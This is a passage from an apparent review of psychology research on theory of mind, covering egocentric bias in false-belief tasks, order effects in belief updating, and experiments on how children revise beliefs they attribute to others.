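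*Egocentric bias across mental and non-mental representations in the Sandbox Task* (Samuel, Legg and colleagues, 2018) then tested whether this extra drift depends on reasoning about minds. Participants again drifted more for beliefs than for memory, but they drifted just as far as they did for beliefs when they had to show where the object was in an out-of-date film. As with the photographs in earlier experiments, much of the difficulty seems to come from using a record that no longer matches the present.

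A follow-up by Samuel, Legg and colleagues (2018), *The unreliability of egocentric bias across self-other and memory-belief distinctions*, tested 153 adults online and did not find even the earlier difference between beliefs and memory. Everyone answered questions about where they themselves remembered a character burying an object. Depending on their group, they also answered where the character remembered burying it, believed it to be, or would look for it.

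People's answers drifted towards the new location in every condition, by a median of between 1.7% and 4.3% of the container's length. They did not drift significantly further when the question was about the character, but the strength of the evidence for this depended on the question's wording. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another, and researchers often treat three as the minimum for useful evidence. The Bayes factor in favour of no extra drift was 15 for what the character remembered and 11 for where the character would look, which is the usual sandbox question. It was only 1.2 for what the character believed, which is inconclusive.

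On the memory questions, participants had to recall where they had seen someone put an object, and their answers also drifted toward the object's later location. This is interference within a person's own memory. It probably causes some of the drift on belief questions too, since an observer who misremembers where Sally buried the toy will also misjudge where she thinks it is.

Another weakness of the control question is that participants need only recall where Sally put the toy. As O'Connor and colleagues point out, the belief question also requires them to recall whether she saw Ann move it, and then infer where she will look. Someone who forgets that Sally was indoors will point to the new location even if they have no egocentric bias.

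O'Connor and colleagues looked for such mistakes in the data from Bernstein's *Hindsight Bias and False-Belief Reasoning From Preschool to Old Age* (2021). Adults' answers to both the belief and memory questions clustered around the old and new locations. When they removed everyone who had pointed 14 inches or more from the correct place, the difference between the two questions shrank to 0.46 inches and was no longer significant. This counts more against anchoring and adjustment than against Leslie's account. Anchoring should produce many small shifts, which did not reliably appear in the reanalysis, whereas failed suppression should produce the large errors that the reanalysis removed. Forgetting could also explain those large errors.

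Bernstein's study also compared false-belief errors with hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate, after learning an outcome, how well one could have predicted it. Avoiding either one requires people to set aside something they know, so people who are generally poor at this should show more of both. But the study found no correlation between the two.

### Following the path of a computer mouse

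O'Connor and colleagues wanted to observe interference from participants' own knowledge while they were answering. They showed participants 20-second videos in which a woman watches a man put keys in a red or blue cup. In false-belief videos, she leaves, the man moves the keys to the other cup, and she returns. In true-belief videos, she returns before he moves them. Participants then answered either a belief question ("Where does she think the keys are?") or a reality question ("Where are the keys currently hidden?").

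Participants answered by moving a mouse from the bottom of the screen to a red or blue box in one of the top corners. They had to start moving within a second of the question appearing, even if they had not yet decided. If someone is drawn to the wrong answer while deciding, their path should bend towards it before they reach the right one. The main measure was the greatest distance between the path and a straight line to the chosen box, on correctly answered trials.

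Each participant answered 32 belief questions and 32 reality questions, divided equally between the two kinds of video. Another 64 questions, about things like the colour of someone's shirt, made it harder for participants to guess what to pay attention to. The instructions did not say that the experiment was about beliefs.

Crossing two questions with two kinds of video gives a 2 × 2 design that separates egocentric bias from two other sources of difficulty that a simpler comparison would mix with it.

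| Video | Question | Extra work of answering about a belief? | Belief and reality conflict? | Own knowledge gives the wrong answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | Reality | No | No | No |
| True belief | Belief | Yes | No | No |
| False belief | Reality | No | Yes | No |
| False belief | Belief | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If people answer belief questions more slowly than reality questions after a false-belief video, the delay could come from the extra work of answering about any belief. If they report false beliefs more slowly than true ones, the delay could come from having two conflicting locations in mind, which may slow people down even if neither is stronger. If these were the only causes of delay, the gap between belief and reality questions should be the same after true-belief and false-belief videos. Egocentric bias should make the gap larger after false-belief videos (an interaction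 between question and scenario), because the participant's own knowledge points to the wrong answer to the belief question only in that case.

Most earlier response-time experiments with this design, including Back and Apperly's, had not found the interaction. O'Connor and colleagues looked for it in errors, mouse paths and response times. They measured response times from the first movement to the click. They analysed data from 76 participants in each of their first two experiments. The table gives the Bayes factors in favour of no egocentric interaction.

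| Measure | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 4.0 | 20.2 |
| Bend in the mouse path | 23.7 | 12.7 |
| Response time | 14.1 | 15.5 |

In Experiment 1, participants made more errors and took longer on belief questions than on reality questions, and after false-belief videos than after true-belief ones. These two effects did not interact significantly in errors or response times. They did interact in the mouse paths, but in the opposite direction to the one expected from egocentric bias. After true-belief videos, the paths bent more for belief questions than for reality questions, while after false-belief videos there was no reliable difference.

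### The timing of the question

The videos in Experiment 1 had a flaw that could have hidden the bias. The question appeared about 2 seconds after the man moved the keys in true-belief videos, but about 6 seconds after in false-belief videos, because the woman first had to come back into the room. During the longer delay, participants may have become less sure where the keys were, and a location they only half remembered would not interfere much. They also did worse on reality questions after false-belief videos, which fits this explanation.

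In Experiment 2, O'Connor and colleagues shortened the false-belief videos to 14 seconds, so that the question appeared as soon as the keys were in the second cup. This made the participants' own knowledge as fresh as possible, but they still showed no sign of egocentric bias. The reversed interaction in the mouse paths disappeared, and the paths now bent more overall on belief questions.

Participants still made more errors after false-belief videos, and their paths still bent more. They also took longer to start moving, but once they had started, they no longer took significantly longer to finish a response. Uneven timing therefore explains only part of the poorer performance after false-belief videos in Experiment 1. The false-belief videos were now six seconds shorter than the others, so participants may have started more slowly simply because the question caught them unprepared.

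Participants might also have avoided the bias by concentrating on the woman's belief throughout. Experiment 3 tested this with the original videos and another 76 people, who were told to concentrate on her belief. Belief questions were no longer harder than reality questions. After false-belief videos, participants were slower on reality questions and their paths bent more, presumably because the woman's belief now pulled them towards the wrong cup. Experiment 1 did not show this pattern, so its participants had probably not been concentrating on her belief. The result also shows that the method can detect an interaction.

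These are the strongest results against egocentric bias in adults who are trying to report a simple false belief. They do not rule out a small bias, because O'Connor and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation). Practice might also have reduced any bias, since each person answered 128 questions. In *How to eliminate (and even reverse) egocentric bias in perspective taking*, Samuel and colleagues (2025) found that practice can make responding from another person's visual perspective as easy as responding from one's own. However, O'Connor and colleagues also found no bias in the first half of their trials or in each person's first trial of each type, although the first-trial analysis had little statistical power.

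### Can someone else's belief distort one's own?

Experiment 3 suggests that an attributed belief can interfere with an observer's answers about reality. In *Testing "quarantined" metarepresentational accounts of Theory of Mind*, Samuel, Lurz and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attributed belief can also change where people search. A participant and a partner watched an experimenter bury a ball in a metre-long trough of sand. The experimenter then moved the ball 50 centimetres, sometimes while the partner was out of the room, and the participant had to mark where the ball was.

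In the first experiment, with 34 participants, those who had just named the colour of the partner's glove placed their marks about 1.1 centimetres closer to the ball's old location when the partner wrongly believed it was still there. There was no such shift when participants had just worked out which hand the glove was on, and the average shift across both conditions was not significant. In a second experiment without the glove questions, the shift was about one centimetre.

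In the third experiment, Samuel and colleagues recruited more people and hid the ball's move, so participants did not know its true location. They expected the partner's belief to have more influence on participants who had no firm knowledge contradicting it, but they found no influence. They conclude that the results fit better with the view that adults keep other people's beliefs separate from their own picture of the world. This is compatible with the mouse-tracking results, because a conflicting belief could slow an answer or briefly bend the mouse's path without changing where the person finally decides to search.

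### The costs that remain

If egocentric bias is absent or very small in these tasks, the difficulty of reporting a false belief must come mostly from other sources. One is the work of answering any belief question. O'Connor and colleagues suggest that participants worked out the woman's belief retrospectively, whereas a reality question only required them to recall where the keys were. This explains why belief questions were also harder when the woman's belief was true and participants had no conflicting knowledge to suppress. As in the 2006 experiment, the extra difficulty disappeared when participants were told to follow the woman's belief, so it probably does not come from reading the question.

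The result for true beliefs is also relevant to Cohen and German's suggestion that people work out another person's belief immediately and then forget it. In the true-belief videos, the woman saw the keys move about 2 seconds before the question, so participants had little time to forget her belief. They were still slower to report it than to report the keys' location, which fits better with the idea that they worked out her belief after reading the question.

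The other drop in performance comes from events that leave two people with different information. Participants did worse after false-belief videos even when they only had to say where the keys were, so they must have processed something about the woman's perspective while they watched. O'Connor and colleagues offer three possibilities. Participants may sometimes have worked out her belief spontaneously and held two conflicting locations in mind. They may have noticed only that she was missing a fact. Or an efficient system may have registered where she last encountered the keys, as the two-system theory proposes.

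In the first two experiments, the conflict made belief questions and reality questions harder by about the same amount. Egocentric bias would have made the effect larger for belief questions. A further test would be to remove the belief questions. If false-belief videos still made it harder to report where the keys were, people would be taking account of the woman's perspective even when the task gave them no reason to.

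## Experiments on the order in which evidence arrives

Evidence about what someone believes often arrives in pieces, and the pieces may conflict. An order effect is a difference in judgement caused only by the order in which the same evidence arrives. Recency effects favour the latest item, and primacy effects favour the earliest. Psychologists have studied order effects for decades, but nearly always by asking people for their own opinion about a plane, a defendant or a deck of cards. Much less is known about how order affects the beliefs we attribute to others.

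### The belief-adjustment model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published an influential account of order effects in 1992. In their belief-adjustment model, people start from their current belief and adjust it as each new item arrives:

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ[s(xₖ) − R]

- Sₖ is the strength of the belief after k items, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and Sₖ₋₁ is its strength just before the latest item.
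- xₖ is the latest item, and s(xₖ) is how strongly the person thinks it supports or opposes the belief.
- R is the reference point against which the person compares the item.
- wₖ is the weight of the adjustment, from 0 to 1.

In evaluation mode, one of the model's two modes, the person judges whether a single claim is true. R is 0, and s(xₖ) runs from −1 to +1. Negative evidence has weight αSₖ₋₁ and positive evidence has weight β(1 − Sₖ₋₁), where α and β are the person's sensitivities to each. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe this as a contrast effect, in which negative information lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, and positive information raises it less.

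Suppose someone starts at 0.5, has both sensitivities at 1, and receives two equally strong items that conflict.

| Order of evidence | After one item | After both items |
|---|---|---|
| +0.6, then −0.6 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32 |
| −0.6, then +0.6 | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68 |

The later item has more influence in both orders. The two results differ by 0.36, the product of the two strengths (0.6 × 0.6), and this difference would be the same from any starting belief. The model therefore predicts a recency effect when evidence conflicts, and a larger one when the items are stronger.

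When all the evidence points the same way, the model predicts no order effect in this mode. For example, items of +0.6 and +0.3 remove 60% and 30% of the remaining doubt, so together they raise a belief from 0.5 to 0.86 in either order.

In estimation mode, the person places something on a scale, such as how likeable a new colleague is. R is now the current belief, so each step moves the belief part of the way towards the new item. The belief becomes a running average in which later items dilute earlier ones, which can produce recency even when every item is favourable.

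The model predicts primacy mainly when people judge a short series of simple items only once, at the end. In that case, they use the earliest item as a starting point and adjust it once for all the others. Hogarth and Einhorn also expected a drift towards primacy in long series, as people become less sensitive to new evidence.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the formula in probability theory for updating a belief given new evidence. It multiplies the odds of a claim by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

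*The Structure of Sequential Updating* (Sarnoff, 2025) uses a card task with two decks. Deck A has six blue cards and four orange ones, and deck B has four blue and six orange. A wheel spin selects one of the decks with equal probability. The participant then sees cards drawn from that deck one at a time, and each card goes back before the next draw. A blue card is 1.5 times as likely to be drawn from deck A as from deck B, so each blue card multiplies the odds of deck A by 1.5, and each orange card divides them by 1.5.

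If the odds start even, drawing blue, blue and then orange gives 1 × 1.5 × 1.5 ÷ 1.5 = 1.5, or a 60% chance of deck A. Drawing orange, blue and then blue gives the same odds, 1 ÷ 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 1.5. Only the number of cards of each colour matters, because the deck stays the same throughout and, for a given deck, no card affects the chances of the next. Under the same conditions, two equally strong but conflicting pieces of evidence should cancel out and return a belief to 0.5, not to 0.32 or 0.68.

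### Tests of the model

Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1996), in *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating*, asked 40 students to play the captain of a naval ship and decide whether approaching planes were friendly or hostile. The two clues were whether the plane was on a commercial air route and whether it identified itself after a radio warning. After 50 practice planes with feedback, the students rated a plane that was off the route but had identified itself. Those who learned of the identification last rated the plane as friendlier than those who learned of the route last (F(1,38) = 13.41; values above about 4.1 are statistically significant). This recency effect also appeared in their decisions during practice for the same pair of clues. Such planes were actually friendly half the time.

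Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues (1993), in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, also found recency when evidence conflicted, and the effect was larger when the items were further apart in value. It persisted when they trained participants to understand the task and assess the evidence. But the distance between the items was the main influence on the size of the recency effect whether or not the items conflicted. This contradicts the model, which predicts no order effect for consistent evidence in evaluation tasks. A running average with a fixed weight would fit better, because its order effect depends on the difference between the items and not on whether they are on opposite sides of zero.

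The model also can't easily account for favourable evidence that makes people doubt the case it supports. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, had 723 people judge whether five hidden sticks were longer or shorter than 5 inches on average. Two contestants, each with a financial interest in a different verdict, took turns to reveal one stick. When the first stick supported the contestant's case by only an inch, participants who expected contestants to show their best evidence moved away from that case, to 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. Participants who didn't expect this stayed at 50.1.

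When R is 0, favourable evidence can never lower a belief. Other researchers had proposed a version with a higher R, so that weak favourable evidence can lower it. Barnett and colleagues found that their model, in which the judge considers why the contestant chose that stick, fitted the data better. They also found a recency effect once the other contestant had shown a stick.

### Does experience remove order effects?

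Three of the same researchers, Wang, Zhang and Johnson (2000), used the plane task again with much longer training in *Human Belief Revision and the Order Effect*. They gave 140 students four blocks of 36 practice planes and tested them before, between and after the blocks. Before any training, the students rated a plane's friendliness at 41.9 out of 100 when the unfavourable clue came last and at 50.8 when the favourable clue came last. This recency effect was still present after one block but had disappeared by the end of the third, so the 50 practice planes in the 1996 experiment may have been too few to remove it.

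Wang and colleagues attribute the change to confidence. They argue that a belief based on little experience is easy to change, so people overreact to whatever they hear next, and that they overreact less as they gain experience. In two of the three groups, students' ratings did move less in response to each clue as training went on. But the students rated only how friendly the plane was, not how confident they were, and practice also taught them how often friendly planes occurred. Confidence is therefore one possible explanation for the effect of training.

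Experience can remove recency, but it does not do so reliably. In *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), three experiments with the same clues and types of plane generally confirmed Hogarth and Einhorn's predictions, even though participants had learned from experience how well the clues predicted a plane's type.

### A minority who overreact

Group averages can also make order effects look more common than they are. In Sarnoff's experiment, participants saw four cards in each round and estimated the probability of each deck after every card. Each participant saw rounds with three cards of one colour and one of the other, and the position of the odd card varied between these rounds.

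Only 14 of 47 participants (30%) showed strong order dependence with the decks described above, and 11 of 48 (23%) did so with more lopsided decks. With the first kind of deck, this minority's estimate for the better-supported deck was 38.1 percentage points lower when the odd card came last than when it came second or third. They often favoured the wrong deck, even though most of the cards supported the other one. One more card of the majority colour brought their estimates back up. The other participants showed no order effect in almost all cases, so few people had a drop close to the average of about 10 points.

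Forgetting cannot explain the overreaction, because the earlier cards stayed on the screen. Sarnoff excluded participants who made mistakes such as updating in the wrong direction on at least half of their decisions, so the proportion could differ among people in general.

Sarnoff also found a problem with the belief-adjustment model that affects the participants who ignored order. In the model, the next belief depends only on the current belief and the new item, so how the person arrived at the current belief shouldn't matter. To test this, Sarnoff also had participants make single updates from probabilities that the experimenter gave them. After three cards of one colour and then one of a different colour, the majority's estimates were 13.1 points higher than when they updated from the equivalent stated probability. Sarnoff suggests that they were considering the whole series of cards.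 If so, a model that keeps only a running total leaves out information that people use.

Results also differ between tasks. *Primacy in causal strength judgments*, a study of how people judge whether one event causes another, lists earlier experiments, some of which found recency, others primacy, and others no order effect.

### Four meanings of "order"

These experiments show how people revise their own opinions, because participants judged planes, sticks and cards and didn't have to say what someone else believed. Applying the results to the beliefs people attribute to others requires an extra assumption, which depends on what "order" refers to.

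| What comes in a different order | Example | Where an order effect could arise |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence that an agent sees | Sally draws a blue card before or after an orange one | In Sally's belief, or in the observer's idea of how she updates it |
| The evidence about the agent's mind | The observer hears that Sally was away before or after hearing that she peeked | In the observer's judgement about Sally |
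| The test questions | The experimenter asks about Sally's current belief before or after her earlier one | In the observer's answers |
| The items in the observer's memory | The observer learned "basket" long ago and "box" just now | In what the observer can retrieve |

### The evidence that an agent sees

Suppose Sally draws two blue cards and then an orange one, and an observer has to say which deck she thinks they came from. Bayes' rule gives the belief she ought to have, but some people overreact to the latest card. If Sally does, an accurate observer will say that she now favours deck B. An attributed belief can therefore depend on the order of the evidence and still be correct.

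Changing the order of events in a false-belief story can change what evidence a character has, not just the order in which she receives it. If Anne moves the marble before Sally leaves the room, for example, Sally sees the move.

The closest experiment on sequences is in *Higher-order learning* (Evdokimov and Garfagnini, 2021). Groups of three people received 30 draws from one of two urns. The first player estimated which urn it was, the second estimated the first player's belief, and the third estimated the second player's estimate. In some groups everyone saw the same draws, while in others each player saw only their own.

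The players who had to estimate someone else's belief took this difference into account, staying closer to even odds when the other person might have seen different draws. But their estimates did not become more accurate over the 30 rounds, and they did no better in a further experiment with ten draws per round. When participants reported both their own belief and another player's, the median difference between the two was zero for the vast majority. Evdokimov and Garfagnini conclude that people update in different ways but fail to allow for this when they think about others. They also found that players gave too little weight to what they had believed before the latest evidence. This base-rate neglect kept players' own beliefs from settling on the right urn.

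Agranov and Detkova (2026), in *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, similarly found that people relied on themselves when predicting others' beliefs. Participants knew another person's initial opinion on a factual statement and how reliable that person's new information was, and predicted what the person would believe afterwards. They expected the person to update much as they did themselves, but to rely less on the initial opinion than they did, and less than the person actually would.

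If people project their own way of updating onto others, those who overreact to the latest card may expect Sally to overreact too. Neither experiment tested this, because Evdokimov and Garfagnini used random sequences and Agranov and Detkova asked about single pieces of information. In research with children, *Changing minds* (Magid, Yan and colleagues, 2017) reports that they predict whether someone will change their mind from that person's earlier belief, the evidence, and how the evidence was collected, but it doesn't show whether they also consider the order of the evidence.

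There seems to be no experiment in which observers watch an agent receive the same evidence in two orders and then say what the agent believes. In a good version, the observers would know from the start which deck Sally is drawing from. Their own belief about the deck would then stay fixed, so any order effect would have to come from their reasoning about her.

### The evidence about an agent's mind

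An observer may also receive clues about a belief in different orders. Leloup, Meert and Samson (2018), in *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation*, come closest to testing this. They analysed data from 37 adults who read 64 short stories. In one, Steve puts a heavy box on a shelf above Nathan. Participants learned what Steve thought would happen and what actually happened, in either order, then chose his punishment on a scale from 0 to 6.

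When participants learned of the harmful belief last, they gave more punishment to people who had meant to cause harm (3.86 against 3.74). They gave less punishment for harmless outcomes when they learned of the outcome last (1.69 against 1.86). Both recency effects are very small.

They are also effects on punishment. The story stated what Steve believed, so a participant could be equally sure of his belief in both orders but give it more weight in one. To find an order effect on attribution itself, an experimenter would need to present two conflicting clues about what Steve believed, then ask participants what he believed. Such direct evidence also appears to be missing.

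### The test questions

Answering one question can change the answer to the next. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (2026) describes a well-known example in which people's opinions of Bill Clinton's and Al Gore's honesty depended on which of the two they judged first. In their second experiment, Leloup and colleagues asked how wrong an action was and how much punishment it deserved. The order affected judgements of punishment but not of wrongness. The researchers think this is because the punishment question is more ambiguous, so people use their previous answer as a guide.

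A little evidence comes from questions about other people's expectations. *Which Expectations to Follow* (2023) used a stag hunt, a game in which both players do best if they cooperate but a player who cooperates alone does badly. Participants chose a move and reported what they expected the other player to do and what they thought the other player expected of them (a second-order belief). The order of these tasks changed the influence of beliefs on choices in only one of six comparisons, and that one did not involve second-order beliefs.

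This is reassuring for experiments on games, but it doesn't cover questions about the past. Asking where Sally thinks the marble is now makes the observer think of "box" just before recalling "basket". This might make the prior-belief question harder, and reversing the order might avoid the problem. Researchers can measure the effect of order by giving each order to half of the participants, but there seems to be no published comparison for these two questions.

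### The observer's memory

People tend to remember the first and last items in a series better than those in the middle, as *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (2024) explains. According to Wang and colleagues, researchers proposed in 1959 that order effects in judgement have the same cause, but later comparisons found that people's judgements were largely independent of which items they could recall.

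Schlottmann (2018), in *How Children Form and Update Beliefs from an Evidence Series*, found further evidence against forgetting as the explanation for recency. Eighty children, mostly aged about 6 or 9, saw four cards, one at a time. Some judged how good a child in a story had been all year from cards showing whether the child had been nice or naughty in different months. The others judged how much treasure a city contained. When children gave a judgement after every card, they showed strong recency. When they judged only at the end, they showed none, although forgetting the early cards should have affected those judgements at least as much. Schlottmann concludes that children update a running average when they judge after every card, but combine the items they remember when they judge only at the end.

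The most direct evidence on memory for attributed beliefs is still Cohen and German's finding that students tracking an object answered faster about the woman's belief when her marker was recent. But in that version of the video her belief was also false from the start, whereas in the other version it began as true and became false later. An experimenter could isolate memory by keeping the events in the same order and changing only the delay before the question.

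### When recent evidence deserves more weight

Bayes' rule gives the same answer whatever order the evidence arrives in, but only if the thing being judged stays the same. The planes and the decks did not change during a trial, so favouring the latest clue was a mistake. But a marble can move, and a person can change her mind. Schlottmann suggests that primacy and recency may both be useful outside the laboratory. Much of what we hear is redundant, so forming an opinion early is efficient, but giving extra weight to recent information helps us notice when the world has changed.

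For example, suppose an observer hears two rumours about where Sally thinks the marble is, first "basket" and later "box". Each has an 80% chance of being right about her belief at the time. If she can't have changed her mind in between and the observer has no other information, the rumours cancel out, leaving a 50% chance for each belief.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that she switched from one belief to the other between the rumours. The probability of "basket" is 80% after the first rumour, but the possible switch lowers it to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. The second rumour then favours "box" by four to one, which leaves "basket" at about 35% and "box" at 65%. Bayes' rule itself now gives the later rumour more weight, because the earlier one may be out of date.

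This applies to the question of what Sally believes now. If the observer is asked what she believed at the time of the first rumour, the same calculation gives a 65% chance of "basket". The later rumour is the weaker evidence for this question because she may have changed her mind before it started. An observer who always favours the latest information will therefore track Sally's current belief well but recall her previous one badly.

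## Experiments in which children must recover an earlier belief

An observer may have to work out what someone believed earlier, either to answer a question about that belief or to correct a mistaken attribution of belief. Psychologists have studied both in children, mostly in separate experiments. The 2018 sunglasses experiment by Király and colleagues concerns mistaken attributions.

### Sunglasses that turn out to be opaque

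The experiment used 18-month-olds and three-year-olds, and each child took part once.

1. The child looks at an ordinary pair of sunglasses, then practises fetching toys from two boxes for a woman.
2. The woman puts an unfamiliar object in each box and closes the lids.
3. She puts on her sunglasses and sits back. A second experimenter makes a "shush" gesture to the child and swaps the objects in front of her.
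4. Both women leave, and the sunglasses stay behind. The child tries them on with a parent's encouragement. For half of the children they are transparent, and for the other half they are opaque.
5. About 45 seconds later, the woman comes back, points to one of the boxes and says that she put a "sefo" there (a made-up word). She opens both boxes so that only the child can see inside, and asks for the sefo.

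The correct object depends on what she saw. If she saw the swap, she means the object now in the box she is pointing to. If she missed it, she means the object she originally put there, which is now in the other box. At step 3, the child has good reason to think she can see. A child who later finds that the glasses are opaque therefore has to remember that she was wearing them during the swap, and conclude that she still believes the objects are where she left them.

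Twelve of the 18 three-year-olds who found the glasses opaque chose the box she had not pointed to, compared with 2 of the 18 who found them transparent (p = 0.002). In both conditions, most 18-month-olds chose the box she had pointed to. Four of 15 chose the other box when the glasses were opaque, and 4 of 16 did when they were transparent.

### Other explanations for the choices

The 18-month-olds might have failed because they always follow a pointing finger, or because they do not understand that opaque glasses block someone's view. In Experiment 2, other 18-month-olds explored the opaque glasses before the swap. Ten of 15 chose the box the woman had not pointed to, significantly more than in either condition of Experiment 1. Infants of this age could apparently take into account that the woman couldn't see the swap, as long as they knew this when it happened. But Experiment 2 had only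 one condition, so its infants could be compared only with those in Experiment 1, and 10 out of 15 is not reliably different from guessing.

Experiment 3 tested three-year-olds on the opposite correction. This time the woman left the room before the swap, and the child went next door to fetch her. Some children found her reading a book beside a covered one-way mirror, while others found her looking through the mirror into the room where the swap had taken place. Fifteen of the 18 who found her reading later chose the box she did not point to, as they should if she had missed the swap. Only 2 of the 18 who found her at the mirror chose that box.

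This rules out the possibility that the children simply assumed people know what happened if they were present and don't know if they were away. It also helps with a weakness in Experiment 1, where 12 out of 18 is not reliably different from guessing either. If the opaque glasses had merely confused the children, about 9 of 18 would have chosen the other box, which would still have been significantly more than 2 of 18. Király and colleagues reply that guessing is the wrong baseline, because children normally hand over the object that someone points to. Experiment 3 is better evidence against guessing, because the children chose consistently in both conditions.

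The samples are still small. Each child made one choice, and another nine 18-month-olds and four three-year-olds in Experiment 1 made no usable choice. The measure is also indirect, because nobody asked the children what the woman believed. A child could have worked out that she had missed the swap without representing where she thought each object was. Three-year-olds usually fail when an experimenter asks them directly about a false belief, so it matters how much their choices in this task reveal about their understanding of belief.

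### When children work out the belief

Király and colleagues consider three accounts of what the successful three-year-olds did. In the account they find most plausible, the child attributes a true belief to the woman during the swap and corrects that attribution after discovering that the glasses are opaque. To do this, the child must have stored how the woman came to have the belief as well as the belief itself. On this account, 18-month-olds failed because they had not stored that information or could not retrieve it.

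Alternatively, children may attribute beliefs only retrospectively, starting when the woman asks for the sefo. In that case, the 18-month-olds might have remembered everything but not realised that the glasses mattered.

Alternatively, the child may start with a single record of where the objects are, marked as shared with the woman. On discovering that the glasses are opaque, the child would search for anything else that needs correcting, recall the swap, and create a separate record for her containing the old locations. In this case, the 18-month-olds' search might not have reached the memory of her wearing the glasses.

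The experiment cannot distinguish between these accounts, but all three require memory of a particular event, so it is a stricter test of episodic memory than some earlier experiments. In one of those, three-year-olds dug up a locked treasure chest and later chose a key to take back to it, if the delay was no more than 15 minutes. A child could do this by remembering only that the sandbox contains a locked chest. In the glasses experiment, knowing that a pair is opaque does not help unless the child remembers when the woman wore them. (A Bayesian model can treat the discovery that the glasses are opaque as late evidence about what she saw.) But the delay was only about a minute, so the experiment does not show whether children could make the same correction the next day.

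### Eighteen-month-olds and the one-way mirror

Király and colleagues gave the mirror task only to three-year-olds in 2018. In 2023, they gave it to 18-month-olds, who succeeded. Thirteen of the 15 infants who found the woman at the mirror chose the box she pointed to, compared with 2 of the 17 who found her reading and 2 of the 16 who stayed in the room and learned nothing new.

The 2018 result suggested that 18-month-olds cannot revise a belief they have attributed to someone. The new result suggests that they can at least stop attributing a false belief to someone. The 2023 paper's explanation is that people may not attribute a belief to someone who seems to know the same things as they do. If so, infants in the sunglasses task had no attributed belief to revise and had to work one out from scratch.

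The paper compares this with an experiment in which two-year-olds watched someone use a long wooden spoon to reach an object. A week later, the children remembered the spoon if it had been useful at first, and stopped using it when it was no longer needed. But if it had been unnecessary at first and became useful later, they did not recall it. In both cases, young children seem able to drop a conclusion they have already drawn, but not to go back and draw one they missed.

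A simpler possibility is that the mirror task is easier because of what has to replace the old belief. In that task, the infant learns that the woman saw the swap, so the infant can attribute to her its own knowledge of where the objects are now. In the sunglasses task, she lacks that knowledge, so the infant has to recall where the objects used to be. One mechanism that Király and colleagues propose for the mirror task is that infants fall back on their own knowledge, which would not require them to recall the original event. That seems like a reason to expect the mirror task to be easier, although they see no reason why revising a false belief should be easier than revising a true one.

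Infants who became unsure what the woman believed might also have followed her pointing by default. Király and colleagues argue that these infants would still have had to attribute a false belief to her and notice a reason to discard it. But the infants would not have had to work out her new belief, so the mirror experiment is better evidence that infants discard attributed beliefs than that they reconstruct them.

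### Disagreement about the sefo task

The sunglasses and mirror experiments build on a 2010 task by Southgate, Chevallier and Csibra. In their version, the woman either watched the swap or was out of the room, and 17-month-olds chose the correct object in both cases. In *Actions do not speak louder than words* (2020), Wenzel, Dörrenberg and colleagues tried to replicate this result in two laboratories and also tested older children. The table shows how many children chose the box that the woman had not pointed to, which is correct only if she missed the swap.

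| Age | She missed the swap | She saw the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 17 months | 9 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| 2 years | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 3 years | 8 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| About 4 years | 0 of 24 | Not tested |

Adults who watched a video of the task mostly chose correctly, so it can measure belief attribution in people who understand what the woman wants. For children, it may be harder than the spoken tasks it was meant to improve on. The four-year-olds who all followed the woman's pointing did better when an experimenter asked them directly what she thought was in the box, though still only at chance. Two-year-olds did no better when Wenzel and colleagues gave the woman a clearer reason to need help, or to need one particular object.

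In *Pragmatics for infants*, a reply to the replication, Rubio-Fernandez, Southgate and Király (2021) object that Wenzel and colleagues changed what the woman said. With the 17-month-olds, she tapped a box, asked whether the child knew what was inside, and said "I want to play with this!" A child could reasonably take her to want whatever was in that box. Most of these infants also had an easier version of the practice game, which may have left them less engaged. Two of the reply's three authors had worked on successful versions of the task, but their point about wording is a good one. It does not explain the two-year-olds' results, however, because the woman told them there was a sefo in the box, wording that had worked in 2010. The easier practice game probably does not explain the infants' results, since those who met the original standard in practice did no better than the others.

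Wenzel and colleagues object to the wording that Király and colleagues used. The woman began by asking, "Do you remember what I put here?" The object she had put there was now in the other box, so a child could choose that box by answering the question literally, without thinking about her beliefs. But she asked the same question in every condition, and nearly all the three-year-olds who knew she had seen the swap chose the box she was pointing to. Wenzel and colleagues suggest that these children may simply have obeyed the pointing. Even so, the children must have been sensitive to what she had seen, or they would have behaved the same way in both conditions. The wording therefore makes it less certain that they worked out the content of her belief, but it doesn't explain the effect of the glasses or the mirror.

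### Where toddlers look

Evidence for prospective tracking in infancy also comes from experiments that measure where children look before someone acts. In an influential 2007 study by Southgate, Senju and Csibra, a puppet hides a ball in one of two boxes while a woman watches from behind a panel with a window above each box. She turns away, and the puppet takes the ball. Most of the 20 two-year-olds in the analysis then looked at the window she would reach through if she still believed the ball was where she last saw it.

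*The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* (Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues, 2018) reports two failures to replicate this result, with 48 and 78 children. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, 2021) used the original videos with 160 two-year-olds in Copenhagen and Budapest. Two of the original researchers took part in the replication. After exclusions, 22 of 49 children looked first to the correct side, no better than chance.

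As in the original experiment, the replication's main analysis covered only children who had looked to the correct side on a practice trial in which the woman knew where the ball was. Of the 90 children with usable data, 49 (54%) did. The videos therefore did not reliably get children to predict what the woman would do, even when she had no false belief. Kampis and colleagues conclude that nobody should use the 2007 result as evidence that two-year-olds attribute false beliefs, but that their own failure to replicate it is not evidence that two-year-olds can't.

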